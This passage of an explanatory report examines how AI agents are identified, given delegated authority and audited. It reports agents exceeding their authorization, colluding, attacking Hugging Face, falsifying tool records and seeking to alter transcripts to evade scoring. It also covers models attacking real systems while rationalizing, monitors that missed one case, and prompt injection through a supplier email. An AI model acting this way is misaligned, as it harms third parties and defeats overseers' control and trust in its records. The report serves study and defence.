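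If that person is signed in, Entra can issue the agent a token that names both the user and the agent. Microsoft recommends this for agents that work on someone's behalf. The same agent can use its own permissions for background jobs, so developers have to choose the right kind of token for each operation. If they use the agent's own token to carry out Alice's request, the ordering system doesn't receive her name and applies the agent's permissions instead of hers.

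*AI in the Enterprise Is Crossing a Control Boundary*, a practitioner's guide to Microsoft's system, argues that companies that give an agent a directory entry still need application logs to establish what it retrieved and why it acted. According to the guide, an ordinary service principal is adequate for a predictable application with a language-model feature, but a dedicated entry is worthwhile once an agent has its own role and uses tools with real authority.

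By that standard, Alice's purchasing agent should have its own entry, but her orders also need a token that names her. The entry alone would be enough for the overnight security-log agent, because it has no individual user to name and a team can sponsor it.

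## How do technical standards show that an agent acts for someone?

OAuth, the method from the photo-printing example, already produces access tokens that identify both Alice and her agent. These tokens are good evidence of who approved the agent's access and which software received it, but much weaker evidence of what Alice wanted the agent to do. Several newer proposals try to provide stronger evidence of what she wanted.

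### From sign-in to access token

When a user delegates to an agent, Kasselman and colleagues recommend a sequence that OAuth calls the authorization code grant. For the purchasing agent, it would work like this:

1. The agent sends Alice's browser to the company's authorization server with a request for the access it needs.
2. Alice signs in there, preferably with a passkey or another method that a fake website can't capture.
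3. The server shows her the access the agent wants, such as permission to read the parts catalogue and place orders, and she approves it.
4. The server sends a short code to the agent through her browser.
5. The agent presents the code directly to the server and proves its own identity with its workload credential.
6. The server issues an access token, which the agent attaches to its requests to the ordering system.

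The fifth step stops anyone who intercepts the code from exchanging it for a token. A simplified version of the resulting token might look like this:

```
{
  "client_id": "spiffe://alices-company.example/purchasing/reorder-agent",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "ordering-system",
  "scope": "catalogue.read orders.create",
  "exp": "10:15"
}
```

Each line is a claim, and the authorization server certifies them all by signing the token. `client_id` identifies the agent, and `sub` (subject) identifies Alice. The other three specify the token's audience (the system that should accept it), permissions and expiry time. A real token would also identify the server that issued it and give the expiry time as a number.

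Kasselman and colleagues require the ordering system to consider both identifiers when deciding whether to allow a request. If Alice's account has a $10,000 limit, the system would refuse the $48,000 order but accept one for $9,000. Both orders would break her instruction, because she gave the agent a lower limit than the one on her account.

The token also does not show that Alice asked for a particular order. She approved access to the ordering system, and the agent can typically use one token for many transactions until it expires.

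An agent with no individual user, such as the overnight security-log agent, gets a token for itself without anyone signing in or approving anything. The `client_id` claim still identifies the agent, and `sub` normally does too. Carleton's grant for hosted agents also gives an agent access under its own identifier. A token of this kind can be as secure as a delegated one, but only the delegated token contains Alice's name.

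### Delegation and impersonation in token exchange

Alice's order may pass through several programs. For example, the ordering system might have to check a budget system to see whether her department has money left, and it needs its own token to do that. The IETF standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* lets a program trade the token it received for a new one. The program sends a subject token, which represents the person it is acting for, and can add an actor token, which represents the program itself. The new token can have fewer permissions than the old one and work with only one other system. In the standard's example, the new token lasts one minute.

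If the server treats this as delegation, the new token can include a claim called `act`, for actor:

```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "ordering-system" }
}
```

The budget system can then see that the ordering system is calling for Alice. An impersonation token would identify only Alice.

The server can limit an impersonating program to a few permissions, a short period or even a single use. The record still won't show whether Alice or the program acted, and how much that matters depends on the program. A budget check follows fixed rules, so a company may not care whether it appears to have been made by Alice or the ordering system. But an AI agent may have chosen the supplier itself, and someone investigating the order would need to distinguish its choice from hers.

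Using token exchange doesn't guarantee delegation. The actor token is optional, and the request in the worked example doesn't include one. Even when a program supplies one, the authorization server's policy determines whether the new token identifies both parties.

### When one agent calls another

Suppose the purchasing agent asks a separate quotation agent to collect prices. The quotation agent has to read the parts catalogue but has no reason to place orders. The purchasing agent calls it with a token that identifies Alice. The quotation agent sends this to the authorization server as the subject token, adds proof of its own identity as the actor token, and asks only for permission to read the catalogue. The server could then issue this:

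```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "parts-catalogue",
  "scope": "catalogue.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "quotation-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "reorder-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` claim identifies the agent making the request, and the inner one identifies the agent that called it. The permissions have narrowed along the way, so if a supplier has hidden instructions in a catalogue entry and the quotation agent follows them, it still can't place an order with this token. But the standard allows this narrowing without requiring it, so it depends on what the agent requests and what the server's policy permits.

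The record can break at the same point, depending on what the quotation agent presents to the catalogue:

| Token presented | Whom the catalogue can identify |
|---|---|
| Delegated token with the full chain | Alice and both agents |
| Delegated token with only the latest actor | Alice and the quotation agent |
| Impersonation token | Alice |
| The purchasing agent's token, passed on unchanged | Alice and the purchasing agent |
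| The quotation agent's own token | The quotation agent |

The purchasing agent's name could easily be lost. Alice's original token has it in `client_id`, not in `act`, so the authorization server has to copy it into `act` when it builds the chain. McGuinness (2026) points out that existing standards provide the `act` claim but no consistent way to use it across token types or to record what type of entity the actor is. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness's individual draft from April, proposes rules for both.

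Passing a token on unchanged creates a security problem as well as a false record. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds an access token in a log file or crash report and uses it to start a new transaction for a larger amount. They recommend that tools not forward the tokens they receive. They also recommend using transaction tokens within a service made of many small programs. These tokens can include details such as the amount, so a stolen token would not match a request for a different amount.

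Chains that leave the company are harder to control. The agent first exchanges its token for a signed grant, then presents the grant to the other organisation's authorization server, which issues a token under its own policy. Alice's company can't ensure that this token still identifies her or the first agent. Cancelling permission is also difficult, because a token exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the company cancels the old token, the new one may keep working until it expires, unless someone has built a way to pass on the cancellation.

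Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, argues against putting the chain in the token. AAuth is a protocol for agents proposed by Hardt, who edited the original OAuth 2.0 standard. Version 10, from August, still recorded each earlier agent in nested `act` claims, but version 11, from September, removed those claims. Hardt reasons that the catalogue already knows which party is calling, because that party signs the request. The catalogue has no relationship with the agents further up the chain and can't evaluate them, so their names only reveal which software Alice uses.

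AAuth instead keeps the chain on a "person server", which represents the user, authorizes each step and stores the history. An investigator at Alice's company would only have to look there, but the catalogue's owner would have to ask whoever runs the server for the history.

Hardt also rejects the rule that permissions must shrink at every step. A flight-booking service has to ask a payment processor to charge a card, which neither the traveller nor the traveller's agent could do directly. This is a good objection to applying the rule everywhere, but it doesn't justify letting the quotation agent place orders. In AAuth, preventing that depends on the person server and the receiving system's policy.

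### Turning a task into permissions

All of these tokens depend on someone first turning the task, or "mission", into the right permissions, a step that Kasselman and colleagues leave open. Alice's instruction to spend up to $5,000 and buy only from approved suppliers is a simple test of how hard that step is.

An OAuth scope is a list of short strings, and each service decides what its strings mean. The string `orders.create` doesn't include either of Alice's limits. The ordering system's developers could define `orders.create.approved.max5000`, but they would need another string for someone who wanted to spend $6,000. Scopes work well for a fixed set of operations but badly for amounts that change with every task.

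An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests replaces the strings with structured data. A request for Alice's task could include this:

```
{
  "type": "parts_order",
  "max_total": 5000,
  "currency": "USD",
  "suppliers": "approved-list"
}
```

So a permission list can express her instruction if it can include amounts and conditions as well as the names of operations. If the ordering system enforced these fields, it would reject the $48,000 order for both its price and its supplier.

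Somebody would still have to settle what Alice left open. If the maximum applies to each order, the agent could place ten orders for $4,900 each. If it applies to the whole task, some system has to keep a running total that covers any tokens the agent obtains later. The developers would also need to decide whether the total includes tax and shipping, and whether "approved" means approved when Alice spoke or when the agent placed the order.

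Hardt objects that structured permissions require both sides to agree on every type of request and its fields, which is workable for one service but not for a huge variety of them. Hardt says UMA, an earlier system for sharing access across organisations, stalled because the parties couldn't agree on what permissions meant. The objection matters little for Alice, whose company controls both the agent's requests and the ordering system, but it would matter far more for an agent that buys directly from hundreds of suppliers' websites.

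A language model could fill in the fields, but it might add a zero to the amount or leave out the condition about suppliers. If it fills them in before it opens the supplier's email, the email can't influence the limits, and Alice can check the four fields in a few seconds. But agents often discover what access they need only during the task. Fields filled in at that point are open to prompt injection, because the model has already read material from outsiders.

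### Putting the limits in a signed credential

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) outlines a method for translating natural-language permissions into access rules that people can audit. These rules would support a broader scheme in which an outside service can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for specific actions.

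South and colleagues proposed a credential that extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for logging in. It contains the agent's identity, properties and permissions, along with information about the user, and is cryptographically linked to the user's digital identity. They wanted the agent's limits in the credential because the service it deals with can't see limits written in a prompt. When an agent books a flight, they would have the booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit, instead of giving the model a card number and asking it to stay within budget.

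Their medical example extends the idea beyond permissions. An agent that can process only text logs in to a telemedicine portal with a doctor's basic credentials. The portal treats it as a doctor and gives it the whole patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent makes a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it didn't use all the information. A credential that listed the agent's limitations would have let the portal request a human review.

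This work is a research framework from January 2025, not a standard that companies can adopt as it stands. The later draft by Kasselman and colleagues covers much of the same material on identity and delegation but leaves out the translation.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed, is the most concrete design for purchases. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. The merchant receives a checkout mandate covering the goods, and the companies that handle the payment receive a payment mandate covering the money. These companies include the credential provider, which supplies the payment details.

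If the user is present, she sees the final purchase and signs mandates for it. If she isn't, she signs "open" mandates in advance, which contain her constraints and the agent's public key. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance (the industry body behind passkeys), gives a budget and a list of allowed payment methods as examples of constraints. The agent later signs "closed" mandates for a specific purchase, and the recipients check them against the open ones.

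AP2 treats any agent that relies on a language model as a potential attacker, so the screen where the user gives approval can't depend on a language model, and ordinary, predictable code must check the constraints. If Alice had signed an open mandate for $5,000, the supplier's email could have changed what the agent tried to buy but not the amount she had signed for.

Alice's condition about suppliers is harder to enforce. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of constraint, so a mandate could include a list of approved suppliers. But the merchant has to check the constraints on the checkout, and here the merchant is the unapproved firm. If the firm skipped the check, the credential provider could still refuse a $48,000 payment because it exceeded the limit in the payment mandate. The credential provider could block a smaller payment to the firm only if the payment mandate also included the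 list of suppliers.

AP2's protection against repeated purchases has a similar weakness. The shopping agent must not present another open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous one. But the shopping agent is the only participant that AP2 expects to use a language model, so a cautious credential provider would also want to detect repeats itself.

AP2 doesn't specify how the agent works out what the user wants before drafting the mandates, and it doesn't yet cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw, but agency law determines whether they give the agent legal authority.

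Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance in late April 2026. According to the FIDO Alliance, version 0.2, released at the same time, added support for purchases made without the user present. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that a FIDO working group will develop specifications from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a Mastercard framework. AP2 is therefore a starting point for a future industry standard, and its details may change. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, notes that the donation helps Google stay deeply involved in the field.

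### Leaving the task in words

In Hardt's AAuth, the agent proposes a mission in plain text, which the user can question, change and approve, so the whole task doesn't have to be translated into fields. The person server stores the approved text and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a word. Later tokens include the hash, so an investigator can confirm which text they belonged to. Hardt's example is a trip to Japan for two adults with a budget of "around $5k", a phrase that would lose some of its meaning in a field called `max_total`.

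When the agent asks for access to a new system, the person server can compare the request with the mission, the agent's stated reason and everything the agent has done so far. The user, software or another AI agent can make the decision. Hardt reserves this process for questions of context, such as whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. Conventional policy software handles fixed questions, such as whether the agent has permission to read certain data.

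The person server can't fully protect Alice because it decides when the agent requests a token, and the token can last up to an hour. If the token allows orders in general, the agent can place the $48,000 order without the amount ever reaching the server. The ordering system could prevent this by requiring a new token for large orders, but it can't enforce her $5,000 limit from the text of the mission because it doesn't receive that text. The agent also supplies the stated reason for a request, and the supplier's email may already have influenced the agent.

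A mission can also list approved tools and resources, but Hardt says these lists record what the user agreed to and don't stop the agent from going further. AAuth enforces limits on the agent only through the token.

AAuth also reverses a basic choice in the design by Kasselman and colleagues. Once a person server is involved, the tokens that the ordering system reads identify Alice, usually by a pseudonym, and are tied to the agent's key but don't name the agent. Hardt wants users to be able to change agents without losing their history with a service, and wants to prevent services from favouring particular agent vendors. That makes sense for a consumer with an account at a shop, but Alice's employer would probably want its own ordering system to identify the agent calling it.

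In September the protocol was still an individual draft that no IETF working group had adopted, and Hardt described all four known implementations as "exploratory".

Alice's two limits are fixed questions under Hardt's distinction, because software can compare a price with $5,000 and check whether a supplier is on a list. Her company would do better to put them in structured permissions or in the ordering system's rules. A written mission is more useful for what she didn't specify, namely which parts the company needs and how many.

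## Do agents behave as the controls assume?

Access controls are easier to design when their designers know roughly how the holder of a permission will behave. A short, fixed list suits a program that does the same thing every night. A broad grant suits an employee whose employer trusts them to use it sensibly. When a company puts an AI agent into one of the three technical classes, it also adopts that class's expectations about behaviour:

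| Class | What its controls assume |
|---|---|
| Workload | Approved code behaves predictably. Someone can list the resources it needs in advance. A request outside the list signals a fault or an intruder. |
| Service account | The software's job stays the same, so its permissions can too. |
| Delegated actor | The delegate understands what the person wants, uses judgement where the instructions run out, and fears the consequences of going too far. |

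The assumptions in the last row come from ordinary working life. A manager who asks a colleague to handle something rarely spells out every limit, relying instead on the colleague's good sense and wish to keep the job. These assumptions aren't written into the delegation standards, and an access token limits software whether or not the software has any judgement.

### Listing resources in advance

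*Agents Are More Like Humans Than Workloads*, a post on the blog Unmitigated Risk by a security writer who signs as rmhrisk, argues in detail against the workload model. The author agrees with the usual argument that agents exercise discretion, since they interpret vague requests and choose their own tools, but thinks the environment matters more.

Workloads operate in closed environments, where a company knows which services it runs and which of them call each other. The author compares a workload to a robot arm bolted to a factory floor, which moves bolts from Bin A to Hole B. If the arm reaches for Bin Z, the system can shut it down, because the arm never has a reason to go there. An agent is more like a consultant whom the chief executive has hired to "fix efficiency". Nobody can list the rooms the consultant will need, so the consultant carries a badge that shows who sent them, and a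 guard who checks it can let them into the basement if the problem turns out to be there.

In the post's technical example, someone asks an agent why a company can no longer issue security certificates. The agent might follow the problem from public logs to a supplier's status page and then to a three-year-old wiki page. An administrator could not approve that route in advance without solving the problem.

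The author therefore wants an agent's permissions to resemble a consultant's terms of work, with a scope, some forbidden areas, and rules about when to ask, such as before committing more than $50,000. Systems for human users already have delegation, consent and some forms of escalation, while workload systems mostly list what is allowed. But the author admits that no identity protocol in use fully supports this mixture. The author also still wants companies to check an agent's code, because they can't safely delegate to software they can't verify. The proposal is closer to the design by Kasselman and colleagues than its title suggests, since both put delegation on top of workload credentials.

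In *What is an AI Agent?*, Hood distinguishes workloads, whose tasks developers fix at deployment, from agents, whose tasks emerge while they run and can change halfway through. Hood estimates that more than half of the products sold as agents, and maybe 75%, are scripted automation with a language model added, and says the IETF's phrase "agents are workloads" describes those products accurately. The estimate is a personal reading of the market, and Hood promotes a different protocol, AGTP. Hood also argues that agents need stricter governance as they become more independent, including an accountable owner and a stated scope on every request.

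Unmitigated Risk similarly concedes that today's agents mostly do short, concrete jobs, such as fixing a bug or resolving a support ticket, and that the workload model fits those jobs reasonably well. It predicts that the model will fit less well as agents run for longer on more open-ended problems.

So the assumption holds only for some tasks, even with the same software. To reorder parts, Alice's agent needs the catalogue, the list of approved suppliers and the ordering system, and an administrator can list these in advance. If she asked it why the company keeps running out of parts, it might need sales forecasts, warehouse records or a colleague's old emails, and nobody could say at the start which ones.

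Agents also change tasks, which undermines the assumption behind service accounts. The post describes an agent that receives permission to alter a database for a one-off migration and still has that permission during its next, unrelated job. A misleading input or a bad plan could then lead it to delete a table. An ordinary nightly program poses less of this risk because it does the same job every time.

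### Approved code and unpredictable actions

A company can learn a lot about what an ordinary program will do by checking its code. A model selects an agent's actions, so checking the agent's code does not establish whether those actions will stay within the user's instructions, though researchers can measure this separately.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) expands 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions into 286 tasks in fields such as office work, travel, finance and software development. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions it doesn't authorise. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent may read the forum but may not post there from the user's account.

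The researchers left the unauthorised actions technically possible so that they could observe the agent rather than the access controls. Every task also had an authorised route to completion. The agent could contact a simulated user, who refused unauthorised proposals but never volunteered where the limits were. Four models attempted every task in three agent programs and at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs.

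The agents went beyond their authorization in 19.2% of runs. Of the combinations tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate, at 10.5%, and GLM 5.3 had the highest, at 26.6%. Both models ran in the same agent program at high reasoning effort, so checking only that program's code would have missed a more than twofold difference.

| Comparison | Share of runs that exceeded authorization |
|---|---|
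| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Ordinary pressure or malicious instructions | 23.5% or 17.6% |
| Unauthorised action directly harmful or not | 17.9% or 20.8% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing or didn't | 14.0% or 21.6% |

The second comparison matters most for companies that blame agent misbehavior mainly on prompt injection. Ordinary pressure can come from the wording of a request, an old note in the agent's memory or a message from someone with no bad intentions. The supplier's email to Alice's agent might have been an honest advertisement for a bulk discount, and a filter for malicious instructions would then have found nothing to block.

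The last comparison is harder to interpret. The agents chose when to consult the user, so runs with a consultation may have differed in other ways.

The 19.2% figure comes from tasks that were based on known failures and designed to tempt agents to overstep, so it does not estimate how often they overstep in everyday use. But it does show that approved software can behave unpredictably on short, fairly simple jobs, including the kind that supposedly suit the workload model.

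Fixed lists can still be useful for these jobs. Zhang and colleagues open with an example in which a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete, and the agent deletes several itself. An administrator could have prevented this by giving the agent read-only access to the inbox, without predicting anything about the model.

### When an agent leaves the list

A request for an unexpected resource is a good warning sign in a closed system, but in an open one, agents also make such requests when doing their jobs. Unmitigated Risk acknowledges that an agent looking for unexpected routes resembles an attacker exploring a network, and that only authorization, policy and logging separate the two. In a July 2026 incident, the attackers were a company's own agents, which made the distinction even less clear.

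OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, which evaluates AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote it after six days on OpenAI's premises.

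OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. It told each agent to attack a test program using one particular vulnerability. The test's creators estimated that this was impossible for about 30–40% of the programs. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the following days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that these agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test scored them, so that they could cheat.

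The agents left their messages in an internal service that they needed for installing software, and the minimal permissions for installing software were enough to do this. A list that includes a service doesn't control every use an agent may find for it. Similarly, the purchasing agent placed its $48,000 order through a system it was supposed to use.

An earlier alarm came on 4 July, when heavy activity by agents caused an outage in the same internal service. OpenAI paused some evaluations, dealt with a vulnerability that the agents had used and switched to a clean copy of the service. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and within about a day agents were leaving messages again. The unusual activity was worth investigating, as the workload model would predict. But repairing the service, the natural response to a fault, didn't stop the agents from looking for another channel.

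OpenAI also couldn't have kept these agents out by checking their identity at launch, because they were the agents it had meant to run. About 95% were copies of an internal research model. Most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the lowest rate in the study by Zhang and colleagues. A relatively good record on everyday tasks evidently doesn't rule out serious misconduct under more unusual conditions. Here, those conditions included impossible tasks, encouragement from other agents and a test that ran without the usual safeguards against hacking.

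Repeated checks might have caught more. Some agents altered the software that carried out their tool calls, so the record showed false results. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, and every case was a small test. The live checks that Sheffer requested would be relevant to this kind of tampering.

### Judgement

A good delegate notices when an instruction no longer fits the situation. Unmitigated Risk argues that existing delegation protocols depend on this, because they assume that both parties understand what a request like "handle my calendar" leaves out. An agent may not share the intent behind the instruction. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly adds that societies have spent centuries learning to manage unpredictable people through laws, contracts and hiring. Those institutions are poorly prepared for prompt injection, which the essay compares to an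 employee obeying any note a stranger hands over.

The Hugging Face incident suggests that agents can recognize a limit and still break it. In the transcripts, many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Yet over 90% of the 533 agents that were already active on the message board joined the attack.

Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed it complied. The hacking continued despite these objections. METR's researchers had to rely on AI systems to read most of the material, and they warn that some of the summaries may be wrong or too charitable.

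In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The incidents involved four models and seven runs. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment had left it connected. The instructions also didn't say which systems the model was allowed to attack.

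Anthropic identified two failings: biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its targets were real, and recklessness, in which it kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. To study them, the company edited transcripts from three of the incidents at chosen points and reran the models from there.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed the evidence from that run, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model could therefore recognise such evidence, but during the incident it clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

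Reminders about scope lost much of their effect within three turns. When Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if the message was the last thing it had received, but in 40% if the message came three turns earlier.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Asked whether it had authorization, it said yes 75% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that it had none. The reruns show how much depended on someone raising the subject:

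| What Anthropic added to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 accessed or attacked the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | About 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | About 23%, mostly only reading |
| A direct note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The models responded well to a clear and recent prohibition, but badly when they had to remember a limit or work one out for themselves. This is a problem for Alice, who stated her limits only once, at the start of the task. An employee would probably still remember the $5,000 limit after reading a day's emails. For an agent, a long gap between the instruction and the purchase may itself be a risk, although Anthropic measured the effect in hacking exercises, not office work.

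In a simulated version of the exercise, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, this time correctly, that the environment was a simulation. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, but it has agreed to let METR investigate the incidents independently.

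*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests judgement on more ordinary work. It gave ten models 156 short scenarios and asked whether an agent should act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files. Moving a file to the bin, where the user can recover it for 30 days, is reasonable, but the agent may need to ask before deleting it permanently.

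The models then received 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. All ten stopped to ask less often than they had when judging the same actions. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A company that interviews a model about its policies, as it might interview a job candidate, could therefore be misled about how the model will work.

In separate tests with explicit written rules, three of the models chose correctly at least 97.3% of the time. The models had difficulty with ambiguous instructions, which people also find hard. The three people who labelled Pochampally's 156 scenarios all agreed on only 79 of them. A company that wants an agent with an employee's judgement may not have decided what that judgement would be.

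### Fear of consequences

Unmitigated Risk argues that agents resemble people, but says that they "possess neither liability nor common sense". Both restrain a person who has too much access, and even someone with poor judgement may hold back for fear of dismissal or a lawsuit. Unmitigated Risk therefore concludes that an agent's surroundings must supply the restraints the agent lacks.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. The prospect of an audit usually encourages employees to comply, but it led some of these agents to look for ways to change their transcripts. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its data showed clear interest in doing so, and considers this an underestimate.

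The prospect of failure didn't reliably restrain the agents either. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. However, many of these volunteers had little working time left or believed they could no longer get a passing score.

Employers also rely on the fear that a colleague will report misconduct. METR searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they had no obvious way to do it.

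Anthropic's incidents were milder in that the company found no attempts to conceal evidence and no coordination between agents. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, whose target had become unreachable, tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the test software prevented it. In another experiment, Anthropic reran its research model from the point where the model had found that its target was gone, and told it that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model gave up within four turns every time. Offering an agent an acceptable way to stop may work better than relying on deterrence.

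### Enforcement outside the model

One reply to this is that good controls shouldn't depend on the model's behaviour. The separate component that Bu proposed for holding credentials would work the same way whether an attacker had deceived the model or the model had misunderstood. Sheffer, in the review Bu was replying to, likewise says that when an agent needs a person's consent, the main threat is the agent exceeding its own scope, not an outside attacker.

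Unmitigated Risk, which makes the case for human-style identity, agrees. It calls the instructions in a prompt "suggestions" and says enforcement belongs where the agent can't argue its way past it. The two camps disagree about where an agent's permissions should come from, but they agree that something other than the agent should enforce them.

The 2026 incidents support this reply, but they also show that outside controls can fail. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI had both intended to isolate their agents, but Anthropic's partner made a configuration error, and a shared service at OpenAI let agents see each other's activity. An outside control holds "however the model behaves" only if someone has set it up correctly and it withstands long and inventive probing.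 Anthropic therefore treats secure infrastructure as one layer among several and still wants the model to behave well when the other layers fail.

Open-ended tasks are harder because somebody has to decide what the outside control should enforce. Ordinary code can enforce Alice's two limits, but it can't tell whether reading a colleague's old emails is a sensible step towards finding out why parts keep running out. Unmitigated Risk argues that only another language model could judge this, which would put "the thing you're trying to govern" in charge of the governing.

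Anthropic met a version of this problem when it tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught them reliably. But a set of monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they, like the model, accepted the argument that everything was simulated. Unmitigated Risk recommends asking a person, for now, about requests that no fixed rule covers, and calls this "a workaround, not a solution".

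## What can an auditor reconstruct under each classification?

An auditor may have to explain the $48,000 order a month later. How the company classed the agent largely determines whether the ordering system's log identifies the software, Alice or both. It has little effect on whether the auditor can find out what the agent had read or why it chose that order, because that information is in a different log, if the company kept one.

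### Four records of one order

In these invented records, the ordering system logs the same order under four arrangements:

```
Shared service account
{ "time": "10:04", "account": "stock-service",
  "action": "orders.create", "supplier": "S-219", "total": 48000 }

Agent with its own workload identity
{ "time": "10:04",
  "agent": "spiffe://alices-company.example/purchasing/reorder-agent",
  "action": "orders.create", "supplier": "S-219", "total": 48000 }

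Agent acting for Alice by delegation
{ "time": "10:04",
  "agent": "spiffe://alices-company.example/purchasing/reorder-agent",
  "on_behalf_of": "alice", "scope": "catalogue.read orders.create",
  "action": "orders.create", "supplier": "S-219", "total": 48000 }

Agent signed in as Alice
{ "time": "10:04", "user": "alice",
  "action": "orders.create", "supplier": "S-219", "total": 48000 }
```

A dedicated directory entry such as Microsoft's would produce a record much like a workload identity's. The table shows how fully an auditor could answer the questions from each record alone.

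| Question | Shared account | Workload identity | Delegation | Signed in as Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which software acted? | Any program that uses the account | The purchasing agent | The purchasing agent | Not shown |
| Which person asked? | Not shown | Not shown | Alice, who approved the agent's access | Alice, whether or not she asked |
| What was permitted? | Whatever the account could do | Whatever the agent could do | What the token allowed | Whatever Alice could do |
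| What had the agent read? | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Why did it choose this order? | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

The auditor also needs the rules in force at 10:04 to establish exactly what the company permitted, and an administrator may have changed them since. Kasselman and colleagues let each company choose the format of these rules, as long as people can review them and tell versions apart. Even the rules from 10:04 may not include Alice's $5,000 limit.

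### Orders recorded under Alice's name

An auditor can see that the shared account's record is incomplete. The record from the agent that signed in as Alice is more misleading because it looks complete. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an agent's requests are often indistinguishable from the user's own in system logs, which creates a "black hole for accountability and forensics".

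Alice can't use the record to show that she didn't place the order herself, and an employee who did place an improper order could blame the agent. An investigator might be able to work out who placed the order from the agent's log or from network addresses, but only if the company kept them.

Some older systems accept only a username and password, so they have no place to record a second party. Kasselman and colleagues allow an agent to exchange its normal credential for a secondary one that these systems accept. If the secondary credential is a login in Alice's name, the old system will record only Alice. The company can limit this loss of information by logging each exchange, so that an auditor can match its time to the old system's records, or by giving the agent a separate login on the old system.

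*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also describes a way to recover missing identities from text. The method adds a hidden statistical pattern to each agent's wording, so that an auditor with the right key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. With all agent identifiers removed, it achieved agent-level attribution of 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for the alternatives. That is too low to settle a dispute, and a purchase order contains very little text to analyse.

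### The seven required fields

Kasselman and colleagues require companies to monitor agents closely enough to reconstruct their behaviour and authorization afterwards. The audit logs must be durable and tamper-evident, meaning that an inspector can detect later changes. Operators should also be able to reconstruct the complete chain of a task across every service involved, including the delegated authority, the intermediate calls and the resulting actions. The draft lists seven things that every audit event must record:

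| Required field | Alice's order, under delegation |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | `.../purchasing/reorder-agent` |
| Delegated subject, when present | `alice` |
| Resource or tool | Ordering system |
| Action requested and authorization decision | `orders.create`, allowed |
| Time, and an identifier that links related events | 10:04, `task-881` |
| Posture assessment or risk state that influenced the decision | Approved version of the agent's program |
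| Any remediation or revocation, and its cause | None |

The records for the shared account and for the agent signed in as Alice can't meet these requirements because neither contains an authenticated agent identifier. The workload record can meet them, because the draft requires a delegated subject only when there is one.

The right-hand column doesn't include the supplier or the $48,000. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that the seven fields cover the action but omit its arguments, which determine its effect. A $480 order from an approved supplier could produce the same entries. An ordering system would normally keep the amount anyway, but a general-purpose log might not. Zhao suggests adding the arguments to the required list.

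Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant record contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains. For example, if the records omit the supplier's name, an auditor checking whether the agent bought only from approved suppliers can't find that it complied or that it broke the rule, only that the record can't settle the matter.

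### What the agent had read

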